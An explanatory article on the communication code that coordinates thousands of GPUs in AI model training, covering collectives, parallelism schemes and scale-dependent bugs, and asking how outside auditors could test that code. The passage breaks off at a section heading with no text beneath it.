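# Why the communication code for training AI on many GPUs is hard to test, and who can audit it

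## How thousands of GPUs train one model, and what their communication code does

Companies train large AI models on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Training a single model can take thousands of GPUs several weeks. Each GPU does part of the calculation, and many times a second it needs numbers that other GPUs have just computed. The software that moves those numbers between GPUs is called communication code. A mistake in it can stop the whole job, or let the job continue while the model learns from wrong numbers.

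Some of these mistakes don't show up in a test on a few GPUs, and few organisations have thousands to test on, which raises the question of who can audit the code. An audit here means that someone other than the author examines the code and reaches a supported judgement on whether it does what the author claims.

The first reason to use many GPUs is memory. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text (the forward pass), and the program measures how far off its predictions were. A backward pass then computes a gradient for every weight, meaning how a small change in that weight would alter the error, and an optimizer adjusts the weights accordingly. An NVIDIA technical report, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), adds up the memory needed to train Llama-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The weights fill about 810 GB, the gradients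 1,620 GB and the optimizer's records 4,860 GB. The activations, which are intermediate results that the backward pass needs again, fill another 5,575 GB, for a total of some 12,865 GB. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, which have about 298 GB of memory each, so holding all this data would take at least 44 of them.

The other reason to use thousands of GPUs is time. Forty-four GPUs could hold the model but would need years to train it. Fan and colleagues ran a model with two trillion weights on 12,288 GPUs.

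### Ranks, nodes, communicators and collectives

A node is one server with its GPUs. Nodes commonly have eight GPUs, though those used by Fan and colleagues have four. Their nodes are grouped into islands of 72 GPUs. Each GPU can exchange 900 GB a second within its island over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, but only 100 GB a second between islands. Much of the design of communication code is meant to keep heavy traffic on the faster connections.

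A training job usually starts one process per GPU and numbers the processes. Each numbered process is called a rank. A communicator is a group of ranks that exchange data, together with the connections set up between them. A GPU normally belongs to several communicators at once and has a number in each.

A collective is an operation in which every rank of a communicator must take part. If any rank fails to make the call, the others wait indefinitely. NVIDIA's documentation page *Operations* defines the main collectives. In an all-reduce, every rank contributes a list of numbers and receives the position-by-position sum (or maximum, or some other combination). A reduce-scatter computes the same result but leaves each rank with only its own slice of it. In an all-gather, each rank contributes a slice and receives all the slices in order, with no arithmetic. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather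 is therefore equivalent to an all-reduce.

### A ring all-reduce on four GPUs

GPUs can add numbers together by passing them around a ring, which spreads the traffic across their connections. If they instead sent everything to one GPU, which then sent back the totals, that GPU's connection would carry all the traffic. Patarasuk and Yuan put the ring method together for ordinary computer clusters in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*. It is also used in NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collectives, which most GPU training relies on directly or through a derivative.

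Suppose each of four GPUs holds four numbers, chosen so that the digits of any sum show which GPUs' numbers it includes. GPU 0 sends only to GPU 1, GPU 1 to GPU 2, GPU 2 to GPU 3, and GPU 3 back to GPU 0. In each step, all four GPUs send one number each at the same time. Bold marks a finished total.

| After step | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
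| 1 | 1, 2, 3003, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 44 | 110, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2200, 3000, 4000 |
| 2 | 1, 2202, 3003, 4 | 10, 20, 3033, 44 | 110, 200, 300, 444 | 1110, 2200, 3000, 4000 |
| 3 | **1111**, 2202, 3003, 4 | 10, **2222**, 3033, 44 | 110, 200, **3333**, 444 | 1110, 2200, 3000, **4444** |
| 4 | **1111**, 2202, 3003, **4444** | **1111**, **2222**, 3033, 44 | 110, **2222**, **3333**, 444 | 1110, 2200, **3333**, **4444** |
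| 5 | **1111**, 2202, **3333**, **4444** | **1111**, **2222**, 3033, **4444** | **1111**, **2222**, **3333**, 444 | 1110, **2222**, **3333**, **4444** |
| 6 | **1111**, **2222**, **3333**, **4444** | **1111**, **2222**, **3333**, **4444** | **1111**, **2222**, **3333**, **4444** | **1111**, **2222**, **3333**, **4444** |

In the fourth position, GPU 0 starts by sending its 4 to GPU 1, which adds its own 40 to get 44. In step 2 the 44 goes to GPU 2 and becomes 444, and in step 3 that goes to GPU 3 and becomes 4444. The sums for the other positions travel round the ring in the same way from different starting points, so after three steps each GPU holds one finished total and the reduce-scatter is complete. In steps 4 to 6, the all-gather, the totals go round the ring again, and each GPU overwrites its old number instead of adding to it.

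With N GPUs, a sum starts as one GPU's number and gains one more at each hop, so it takes N−1 hops to complete. Only one GPU then has the total, and passing it to the others takes another N−1 hops, for 2(N−1) steps in all. In each step a GPU sends one N-th of its data, so it sends 2(N−1)/N times the amount it started with. Here, each GPU sends six numbers, one and a half times its original four.

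Patarasuk and Yuan proved that this is the least possible. Two processes must exchange at least two messages to share one sum, and by induction each additional process requires at least two more. Summing a single item therefore takes at least 2(N−1) messages, and some process must send at least an even share of them. (The GPUs can send less if something else does the adding, as some NVIDIA switches now can.) *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counts 2N−1 steps for the same algorithm, or seven for four GPUs. The count differs only because NCCL combines each receive with the next send, so the first step only sends and the last only receives.

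As N grows, the amount each GPU sends levels off at twice its data, but the number of steps keeps rising. A single ring through 12,288 GPUs would need 24,574 steps. NCCL also has algorithms that pass data along a tree, and it selects a ring or a tree at run time based on the message size and the layout of the machines. A test on four GPUs may therefore run different code than a job on four thousand.

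The order of addition can change the total for fractional numbers, because computers store them to a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds back to 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The GPUs summed the first position in the order 1, 2, 3, 0 and the second in the order 2, 3, 0, 1. Patarasuk and Yuan identified this as a weakness of the ring. All ranks still receive the same totals, but those totals can differ slightly from the totals of a run on a different number of GPUs, even when the code has no bugs.

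### Five ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. The copies compute different gradients, so an all-reduce combines them once per training step, before the optimizer runs, and every copy then makes the same adjustment. Frameworks start this all-reduce early, on the layers whose gradients are ready, while the backward pass is still computing the rest. Data parallelism shortens training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs for the weights.

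Sharded data parallelism saves both. Sharding means splitting the weights, gradients or data into pieces that different ranks hold. In the fullest version, known as FSDP or ZeRO-3, no GPU permanently stores a whole layer. An all-gather assembles the layer's weights just before the forward pass needs them, and the GPU discards them afterwards. A second all-gather assembles them again for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and returns each slice to its owner. In an all-gather or a reduce-scatter, each GPU sends (N−1)/N of the data, half as much as in an all-reduce. According to *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the company's benchmark code applies the same factors. Sharding uses three of these operations, while an all-reduce moves as much data as two, so sharding raises the traffic by half. Fan and colleagues give the same ratio.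 The increase is larger if the job splits each step into several small batches, because the all-gathers repeat for each one.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU holds part of a weight matrix and computes a partial result for the same text, and an all-reduce adds the partial results. The all-reduce happens in every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, and the next calculation cannot begin until it finishes. Engineers therefore try to use tensor parallelism only among GPUs connected by the fastest links.

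Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing its sub-networks, called experts, on different GPUs. A small "router" sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of the experts. The tokens travel by all-to-all, a collective in which every rank sends different data to every other rank, and a second all-to-all returns the results. How much each rank sends depends on the text, so message sizes can change at every step. Without careful tuning, this traffic can take up to 60 per cent of training time in a model such as DeepSeek-V3, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. The version of NCCL that Hu and colleagues studied has no all-to-all function, so programmers build one from individual sends and receives.

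Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers, in order, among groups of GPUs called stages. Each stage sends messages only to its neighbours, so no collective is needed. To keep the stages busy, the program divides the batch into micro-batches and follows a pipeline schedule, a fixed order in which each stage processes them and passes results on.

In an example with two stages and three micro-batches, every pass takes one unit of time. At time 1 the first stage runs micro-batch 1 forward and sends the result to the second stage, which is idle until it arrives. At time 2 the first stage runs micro-batch 2 forward and the second runs micro-batch 1 forward. At time 3 the second stage runs micro-batch 1 backward and returns its gradients, while the first stage is idle. Both stages are busy from time 4 to time 6. The first runs micro-batch 1 backward, then 3 forward, then 2 backward, while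 the second runs 2 forward, then 2 backward, then 3 forward. The second stage runs micro-batch 3 backward at time 7, and the first stage does the same at time 8. Each stage works for six of the eight units.

This pattern of alternating forward and backward passes is known as 1F1B. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an account of ByteDance's training system, describes a more finely divided version run on 12,288 GPUs. The order of passes has to match between stages. In the example, the first stage handles the returning gradients of micro-batch 1 before it starts micro-batch 3. If someone wrote the second stage to wait for micro-batch 3 before returning those gradients, each stage would wait for the other forever, which is a deadlock. In PyTorch, the open-source library that much of this software is built on, the schedule is a separate piece of code. It works from the number of stages,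 ranks or micro-batches, and another component carries it out (Huang, Constable and colleagues).

Large jobs combine these methods. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model on 2,048 GPUs, with sharded data parallelism across the cluster and expert parallelism inside each node. NVIDIA's Megatron Core report gives a more complex example with 256 GPUs. For the attention layers, the GPUs form tensor groups of 4, groups of 2 that share a long text, data groups of 8 and pipelines of 4 stages (4 × 2 × 8 × 4 = 256). For the expert layers, the same GPUs form expert groups of 64, again with 4 stages. The code must then combine gradients over different communicators for the two kinds of layer, and rescale the experts' gradients by the ratio of the group sizes. If it used the wrong group or factor, it would still produce a number, and training would continue.

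### From the model to the network

Researchers who write models seldom call collectives directly. Instead, a training framework such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed or PyTorch's TorchTitan uses PyTorch to group the ranks into communicators and call the collectives at the right points in the forward and backward passes. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* describes how a single all-reduce call enters c10d, PyTorch's distributed layer, which records the request and passes it to NCCL.

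That intermediate layer exists partly because NCCL does not check whether the ranks' requests match. All ranks in a communicator have to issue matching collectives in the same order. If they don't, the GPUs hang, and the job stops making progress without reporting an error. PyTorch runs a watchdog that raises an error after a time limit, ten minutes by default.

NCCL then divides the data among parallel channels and starts a program on the GPU that adds and copies it. If the data must leave the server, a helper thread on the server's CPU passes it to the network card. Anyone can read the source code, but Hu and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, call the library's internal design "largely opaque" and wrote their paper to explain it. The layer below NCCL consists of the cables and switches and their own software.

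Large companies often replace parts of this stack. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) gives Meta's reasons for writing NCCLX, a derivative of NCCL that also sits beneath PyTorch. NCCL runs most of its algorithms on the GPU, where they take up processing units the model could use, and it copies data through intermediate buffers. Meta moved the control of many operations to the CPU and sends data directly from where it is stored. Developers had also turned to a second NVIDIA library for mixture-of-experts models, which send messages whose size is not known in advance, and maintaining two libraries doubles the work. Distance was another reason, because Meta's cluster spans several buildings and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. NCCLX shortened the training steps of Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12 per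 cent, which on 100,000 GPUs would be equivalent to adding more than ten thousand.

Most of the other rewrites also aim for speed. Fan and colleagues changed when Megatron's code issues each all-gather. With this and related changes, they trained three models 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as with an existing sharded version. Meta (2026) also has RCCLX, a counterpart of NCCLX for AMD's GPUs. Smaller groups are writing communication code too. PyTorch's *Python First Comms for Researchers* (2026) mentions complete rewrites by people who wanted to tune things they could not change in NCCL, and describes a new way to write this layer in Python, a far easier language than the C++ of the existing libraries. More people are therefore writing more communication code, and new rewrites lack the years of use on other people's clusters that NCCL has had.

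### What a test needs

An ordinary software test has four parts: an input, a controlled environment, a known right answer, and a repeatable result. To test a function that sorts a list, for example, a programmer gives it 3, 1, 2 on a computer where nothing else interferes, and checks that it returns 1, 2, 3. If the function fails, it will fail again when someone reruns the test to look for the cause.

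Creating the input is the easiest part of testing communication code, since anyone can fill a few lists with chosen numbers, as in the table above.

A stable test environment is hard to get because the environment is the cluster itself. Very few organisations have ten thousand GPUs, and those that do cannot keep conditions on them constant. During one ByteDance training run of several weeks, the system built by Jiang and colleagues had to repair and restart the job more than 100 times. They write that "many hard stability issues only emerge at large scale". This instability also makes tests hard to repeat. Thousands of ranks never run with exactly the same timing twice, so a race condition, a bug whose outcome depends on which of two events happens first, may show up in one run and not in the next hundred.

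The tester also needs to know the right answer. For four GPUs with four numbers each, it can be worked out by hand. For a model with two trillion weights, no single GPU can hold the calculation, and even if one could, rounding would make its result differ slightly from the output of the code under test. The tester therefore needs a trusted reference, which is an independent computation of the right answer to compare with that output, and some idea of how large a harmless difference can be.

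Engineers with a large cluster still have that need, and NVIDIA's met it with fewer GPUs. Fan and colleagues measured the speed of their new code on 12,288 GPUs, but they checked its correctness, in the comparison they published in detail, on a model of about 32 billion weights. They trained the model once with the established method on 768 GPUs and once with the new code on 256. Over a trillion tokens, its error on held-out text differed between the two runs by 0.16 per cent on average. Many universities and mid-sized companies could rent 256 GPUs for a shorter comparison of the same kind. A comparison of that size could not catch a fault in the new code that appears only with more than 256 ranks, and how much an outside auditor would miss depends on how many such faults there are.

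## Which bugs need a large number of GPUs

A scale-dependent bug occurs only with more ranks than a small test has. Its threshold is the smallest number of ranks at which it can occur in a given setup. Anyone who can rent two nodes can find a bug with a threshold of 16, but very few companies could ever observe one with a threshold of 65,000.

Many bugs that first turn up in a large run have no such threshold. Large runs exercise more code, for longer, than tests do, so they expose bugs of every kind. Si and colleagues describe a developer at Meta whose job timed out during a collective. A bug in the model code had made one rank of a tensor-parallel group hang before it reached the collective, which all the other ranks in the group had started. A tensor-parallel group usually fits in one node, so the same bug would probably have shown up on one node. In another of their examples, a job on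 8,000 GPUs kept restarting because of a faulty network card, not a bug. Such cases are common. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions.

Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, use a wider definition that covers faults that appear only when some quantity passes a threshold. They collected 444 of these from ten systems that run on many ordinary servers, such as databases and file systems. The quantity was the size of the cluster in only 98 cases, the amount of data in 176, the workload in 154, and the number of simultaneous failures in 16. A fault that depends on the amount of data, such as one that needs a million files, doesn't necessarily need many machines.

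### Lowering only the number of ranks

To find out whether a bug is scale-dependent, a tester can lower only the number of ranks, rerunning the failing job on half as many GPUs, then half as many again, with the same software, model, settings and work per GPU. If the job still fails on eight GPUs, the bug isn't scale-dependent. If the failure disappears at some size, the number of ranks matters, as long as nothing else changed. A bug with a random trigger also becomes rarer on fewer GPUs because it has fewer chances to occur, so the tester needs to run the job many times at each size.

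Reducing the number of GPUs without changing anything else can be hard. With plain data parallelism, the tester can remove copies of the model without changing the work of the remaining GPUs. But with sharded data parallelism, each remaining GPU has to hold a bigger piece of the model, so the job may run out of memory before it reaches the bug.

*A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Jia, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who wants to study the messages between two middle stages of a pipeline on fewer GPUs than the real job uses. The number of stages has to stay the same, so the engineer must shrink the other kinds of parallelism, and the batch with them. That can leave too few micro-batches to fill the pipeline, and the code then needs special handling for a case that never arises in production. Cutting data parallelism to one copy removes the collective between copies,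 along with any bug in it. For some jobs, the paper says, no workable configuration is small enough for the available hardware. Even at companies that train frontier models, engineers may have only tens or hundreds of GPUs for development, because production jobs occupy the rest.

Their main concern is speed, which depends on scale more often than correctness does. A slowdown can start with far fewer than thousands of GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. When its engineers went from 16 nodes to 60 in training, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second (presumably per GPU), and they had to change how they sharded the model to get the speed back.

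### Fixed limits

The simplest bugs that depend on scale occur when the number of ranks exceeds a limit that a programmer or an operating system has set. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, and if it can be negative, 32,768 of them are below zero. Storm, one of the systems that Zhu and colleagues studied, used 16-bit numbers to identify its worker threads, so it could not run more than about 32,000 of them. Network port numbers, which identify the program an incoming message is for, also have 16 bits.

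Limits can also apply to the product of two quantities. Suppose a program joins the slices from all ranks into one long list, and finds where each slice starts by multiplying the rank's number by the slice length. If each slice has 2²⁰ numbers (about a million), the slice of rank 2,048 starts at position 2³¹. That is one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold, so the position typically wraps round to a negative number and the program uses the wrong memory. Because rank numbers start at 0, this failure first appears in a job with 2,049 ranks.

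A reviewer who has noticed the multiplication can cause the same overflow with three ranks by giving each a slice of about a billion numbers (2³⁰). At two bytes per number, the whole list takes about 6 GB, which fits easily on one GPU. The threshold of 2,049 ranks applied only to one slice size, so lowering the number of ranks without enlarging the slices would make the bug look scale-dependent.

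Si and colleagues ran into the operating system's limit on queued connection requests. When a job starts, its ranks connect to a coordinating process, and the operating system queues their requests until that process accepts them. With more than 64,000 ranks, the queue overflowed and the system dropped connections without reporting an error. Meta's engineers traced the cause by imitating the ranks on ordinary CPU servers. They then made each rank retry failed connections, waiting longer each time.

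Memory is another fixed limit. In early experiments for Llama 4, NCCL took up about 10 GB on each GPU, an eighth of the 80 GB on an NVIDIA H100. Each GPU belonged to more than ten communicators, and NCCL set aside separate buffers for each. At the start, it allocated the most memory it might need, including buffers for algorithms that the job never used. A large model leaves little memory free, so an extra 10 GB can make the job crash.

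Most of those 10 GB probably depend on the number of communicators per GPU, which would be the same in a much smaller job with the same mix of parallelism. The part that clearly grows with the number of ranks is NCCL's records of the other ranks, which take about 600 bytes per rank in each communicator. Si and colleagues estimate that such records can take more than 1 GB at 100,000 GPUs. They changed NCCLX to allocate buffers only when a job first uses them, and to pack the records together instead of giving each channel its own 2 MB block. In tests on 64,000 GPUs, these changes cut memory use from 8.09 GB per GPU to as little as 4.2 GB. Meta shared its findings with NVIDIA, and NCCL has had a similar feature since version 2.22.

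### Work that grows with the square of the number of ranks

If every rank has to consider every other rank, doubling the number of ranks quadruples the work. Before training starts, NCCL works out how the GPUs are connected so it can choose good routes. In the version Meta started from, the time this took grew with the square of the number of ranks and reached 10 seconds at 48,000. At that rate it would take about 4 milliseconds at 1,000 ranks and less than a microsecond at eight, so nobody timing a start-up on one node would notice it. Si and colleagues project around 100 seconds at 100,000 ranks. Quadratic growth alone would give only 43 seconds, so they must expect something else to slow it down too.

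Other parts of the start-up also slowed down. The ranks had to contact rank 0 one at a time, so with 100,000 ranks the last one waited 100 seconds to connect. The ranks then exchanged details of their hardware in a series of all-gathers around a ring, each of which took one step fewer than the number of ranks. The whole start-up often took tens of seconds on fewer than 1,000 GPUs but more than four minutes on 96,000, so a test on 1,000 GPUs would have given little sign of the problem.

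Slow work causes a failure when it exceeds a time limit. The route calculation alone would exceed PyTorch's default limit of ten minutes at about 370,000 ranks. Meta had a more immediate reason to fix the delay, because large jobs restart so often. The job on 32,000 GPUs was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 96,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would stop about 28 times a day, or once every 52 minutes. A four-minute delay at each restart would waste nearly 8 per cent of the cluster's time.

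Meta's engineers made several repairs:

- They rewrote the quadratic calculations so that the work grows only in proportion to the number of ranks.
- They replaced NCCL's coordinating process with one that can handle many connections at once. At 16,000 ranks, this cut the time needed to form the ring from 18.45 seconds to 4.1.
- They sent the hardware details round the ring in both directions, which halves the number of steps, and needed four all-gathers instead of seven. For 96,000 ranks, that means about 192,000 steps one after another instead of 672,000.
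- They set up one communicator for the whole job and split the others off from it, where PyTorch had previously set up about ten from scratch.

Together these changes made start-up as much as 11 times faster, which would bring four minutes down to about 22 seconds.

A tester can detect quadratic work long before it becomes slow by counting operations instead of measuring time. ScaleLens, a tool built by Zhu and colleagues, does this on a single machine. In one example, a script adds tables to a database one at a time, up to 128, while ScaleLens counts how often each loop in the program runs. It finds the loops whose counts grow with the number of tables, then searches the code around them for risky patterns, such as a loop that keeps adding to a list in memory or makes other threads wait.

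ScaleLens detected 36 of 55 known faults in three systems. Zhu and colleagues chose those 55 from the two categories the tool can handle, excessive computation and unlimited use of resources. These categories make up 67 per cent of their collection. ScaleLens does not check for logic errors such as Storm's 16-bit limit. It works on Java programs and NCCL is a C++ library, but a tester could count loops in NCCL with other tools.

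### Layouts that need a minimum number of GPUs

Some code runs only when a job combines several kinds of parallelism. Combining tensor, pipeline, expert and data parallelism takes at least eight GPUs in a framework such as Megatron. Each kind splits the job at least two ways, but the minimum is eight rather than 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 because the expert layers regroup the same GPUs that the attention layers use.

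With two pipeline stages, each stage has four of the eight GPUs. For the attention layers, those four form two tensor groups of two. Each tensor group holds a full copy of these layers, so the two groups can process different data. For the expert layers, the same four GPUs form two expert groups of two, which again gives two copies. In general, the number of GPUs in a stage must be a multiple of both group sizes.

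This smallest layout can hide a bug. If neighbouring GPUs form the groups, GPUs 0 and 1 are both a tensor group and an expert group, and so are GPUs 2 and 3. GPU 0 then combines both its attention gradients and its expert gradients with those of GPU 2. Code that mistakenly used the attention layers' communicator to combine the experts' gradients would still give the right result. With 16 GPUs and expert groups of four, there are four copies of the attention layers but only two of each expert, so the same mistake gives a wrong sum.

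| Layout | Attention layers | Expert layers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of parallelism | 2 per tensor group × 2 copies × 2 stages | 2 per expert group × 2 copies × 2 stages | 8 |
| Different numbers of attention and expert copies | 2 per tensor group × 4 copies × 2 stages | 4 per expert group × 2 copies × 2 stages | 16 |
| NVIDIA's example from the Megatron Core report | 4 per tensor group × 2 parts of a long text × 8 copies × 4 stages | 64 per expert group × 1 copy × 4 stages | 256 |
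| The same with two copies of each expert | 4 per tensor group × 2 parts of a long text × 16 copies × 4 stages | 64 per expert group × 2 copies × 4 stages | 512 |

Jia and colleagues' example, the messages between two middle stages, needs at least four stages, which doubles the 16-GPU layout to 32 GPUs. NVIDIA's layout needs 256 GPUs for four stages of 64 each, unless the expert groups are made smaller. It has only one copy of each expert, so a tester would need 512 GPUs to check how the code combines gradients from several copies with groups of the same size.

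Smaller groups usually run the same code, though, so most bugs in how these kinds of parallelism combine should show up on a few nodes, except those that depend on a group's size or on whether it extends beyond one node. Code that a library selects only for large jobs is easier to test if the tester can select it by hand. For example, NCCLX lets users choose between its own algorithms and NCCL's, so a tester can try either on a few GPUs.

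### What the bug studies counted

The closest thing to evidence of how common such bugs are comes from three studies of bug reports on GitHub, where most open-source projects publish their code and track its bugs. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 bugs that developers had fixed in DeepSpeed (168), Colossal-AI (131) and Megatron-LM (9). *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 reports, with their fixes, from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Both studies include DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, so some bugs may be in both samples.

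*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) covers the same three frameworks as Yu and colleagues but leaves out reports that led to a change in the framework's code. Its 849 cases are mostly problems that users could solve by changing their own setup.

Ordinary mistakes cause most of the bugs. Gao and colleagues attribute 19.67 per cent of their cases to misuse of a programming interface, 18.33 per cent to configuration errors and 16.33 per cent to general coding errors. Yu and colleagues also list interface misuse and configuration errors among the leading causes, along with incorrect implementations and missing input checks. The most common symptoms in their study were crashes, wrong behaviour and failed installations, and hangs were the rarest. Of the fixes, 48 per cent changed ten lines of code or fewer.

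In Ma and colleagues' sample, about a quarter of the problems arose during installation or import of the software, and half during training or evaluation. Only 9.3 per cent arose while the GPUs were setting up communication. Nearly half of those came from misconfiguring the environment or the launcher, the program that starts a process on each GPU. Ma and colleagues classify 95 per cent of these communication problems as specific to distributed training, but distributed training can use as few as two GPUs. In one case, a job ran on a single GPU but timed out on several.

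Neither Yu et al. nor Ma et al. recorded how many GPUs each bug needs, and Gao et al. list no such count among their main findings. The individual cases in Yu et al. give some idea. Megatron-LM crashed when the user split the pipeline into two stages, which takes two GPUs. A hang in Colossal-AI required more than one node. Another Colossal-AI bug made a training script fail on a single GPU, so a tester with a large cluster could have missed it.

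Yu and colleagues write that reproducing certain bugs often requires a large cluster. Their detailed example is a DeepSpeed error that needed eight GPUs with 80 GB each and 1,024 GB of main memory. Someone with weaker hardware failed to reproduce it, but a single well-equipped server would have been enough.

Users found most of these bugs by running into them, and very few users have large clusters. A failed installation can be reported by anyone with a laptop, but only someone with more than 64,000 GPUs could have reported Meta's connection failures. Megatron-LM, the framework used for the runs on 12,288 GPUs, accounts for only 57 of the 1,157 cases in Yu's and Ma's samples combined. Large companies often use private frameworks and fix their own bugs, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge their study can't cover. Meta described its start-up problems in its own paper.

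The researchers' selection criteria add to this bias. Ma and colleagues dropped reports that were too vague to reproduce the problem from or that had no comments. Yu and Gao and their colleagues included only bugs that had a fix. A bug that appears only on thousands of GPUs is hard for a stranger to reproduce, comment on or fix, so these criteria are more likely to exclude it than other bugs.

Zhu and colleagues looked for faults that depend on scale in systems other than GPU training. Eight people spent more than a year going through over 199,000 reports and found 98 faults tied to cluster size, or about one per 2,000 reports. This probably understates the share of bugs that depend on scale, even in those systems, because many reports don't concern bugs and the first pass covered only titles and descriptions. The rate could well be higher in GPU training, because every rank in a collective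 has to wait for all the others.

A deliberate search on a modest number of machines can find many bugs. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems in training setups meant for 1 to 16 nodes, but it doesn't estimate how many more would appear on 1,000 nodes.

Some important bugs therefore show up only at scale, but nobody has measured how many. The best-documented examples, from Meta, made jobs slow to start, stopped ranks from connecting or used up memory. They wasted a lot of cluster time, but none of them made a model train on wrong numbers. The companies affected by such bugs have clusters large enough to find them, but an outside auditor working for a regulator or a customer would not.

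A reviewer who knows what to look for can see several of the causes in the code, such as a loop inside a loop over all ranks, or a 32-bit multiplication. But NCCL's source code had been public for years when Meta ran into the quadratic start-up. Meta's engineers found that problem by running the code with tens of thousands of real or imitation ranks.

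## Bugs that appear only under rare timing or after a failure

Meta's connection failures at start-up occurred only with more than 64,000 ranks. Other bugs can occur with just two, but only if the ranks act in an unlucky order or some hardware breaks at the wrong moment. A tester can find these bugs on a small cluster if they wait long enough or can force the unlucky order.

### Deadlocks, races and hangs

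A hang is a symptom, and one possible cause is a deadlock, in which ranks wait for one another in a circle. A job can also hang without a deadlock, for example because one rank is stuck reading a file while the others wait for it. A race condition, where the order of two events decides the outcome, can lead to a deadlock, a crash or wrong numbers.

A deadlock can occur with just two ranks and two all-reduces, A and B. Suppose rank 0 starts with A and rank 1 starts with B. If each GPU runs its collectives from a single queue, rank 0 can't start B until A finishes, and rank 1 can't start A until B finishes. Each all-reduce needs both ranks, so neither finishes.

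Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comprehensive Deadlock Prevention for GPU Collective Communication* that the same mistake is sometimes harmless. A GPU can run work from several queues, called streams, at once. If A and B are in different streams and the GPU has room for both, each rank starts its second all-reduce while the first is still waiting, and both finish. If the GPU has room for only one, the ranks deadlock, because a waiting collective keeps its processing units and the GPU has no practical way to interrupt it. The ranks also deadlock if, between its two all-reduces, each one makes a call that waits for everything on the GPU to finish. Some ordinary calls have this side effect, including one that reserves main memory for fast copying. Code with this bug can therefore pass every test on one type of GPU and hang on another.

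The problem can still occur when every rank calls the collectives in the same order. According to PyTorch, a GPU that receives collectives from two communicators in quick succession has a small chance of running them in a different order from its peers. NCCL 2.26 added a setting that enforces the order.

A pipeline can deadlock because of the size of its messages. Suppose two neighbouring stages exchange data, and each sends before it receives. If the system can store the messages in a buffer until the other side is ready, both sends complete and both stages go on to receive. If the messages don't fit, each send waits for the other stage to receive, which neither stage can do until its own send completes. With a 4 MB buffer, the exchange would work with 1 MB messages in a test and deadlock with 8 MB messages in the real model.

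Programmers of scientific computers have long known about this problem. The MPI Forum's *Semantics of Point-to-Point Communication*, part of the message-passing standard for these machines, calls the exchange "unsafe" and says it will always deadlock with synchronous sends, which complete only once the receiver has started to receive. A tester who makes every send synchronous can therefore expose the bug on two ranks with a message of any size. The MPI Forum's *Correctness* similarly requires programs that mix collectives with individual messages to order their calls so that they cannot deadlock, even if every call waits for the other ranks. For NCCL, NVIDIA's *Point To Point Communication Functions* tells programmers to put sends and receives that depend on each other into one group. Calls within a group proceed independently and should never block each other, according to NVIDIA's *Point-to-point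 communication*.

Experienced engineers still write code with such deadlocks. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes VCCL, a derivative of NCCL that the Chinese company Infrawaves runs on clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs. An early version moved the control of pipeline messages to functions on the CPU, and training occasionally hung. A single CPU thread ran all of a GPU's functions. GPU 0's function for the backward message was waiting for GPU 1, and it blocked the function for the forward message, which GPU 1 was waiting for. The engineers first fixed this by merging the two directions into one group, and later replaced the CPU functions with instructions that the GPU's queues carry out.

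A race in ZeRO++, a 2023 extension of sharded data parallelism for clusters with slow networks, corrupted the model's weights. ZeRO++ keeps the all-gather for the backward pass inside each node. After a layer's forward pass, each GPU copies a slice of the weights into newly reserved memory, so the GPUs in each node together hold the whole layer. The copy runs in the background, and ZeRO++ launches the all-gathers early to save time. If an all-gather started before the copy had finished, it collected whatever was in the new memory, and the backward pass used that as weights.

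Dai, Dharamsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Stability for Large Language Models Training in Constrained Bandwidth Networks*, found the race at LinkedIn. None of the four models they tried, which had 7 to 70 billion weights, trained properly. The measured error either stopped falling or became "not a number", the value computers give for an undefined result. All four trained normally once the program waited for the copy. Waiting slowed training by 6 per cent on the largest model and by about 1 per cent or less on the others. Dai and colleagues used nodes of eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs with a slow network between them, and they write that the problem depends on the hardware and the network. A short test on their machines would have exposed it, but the same test on different equipment might not have.

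### How long a tester would have to wait

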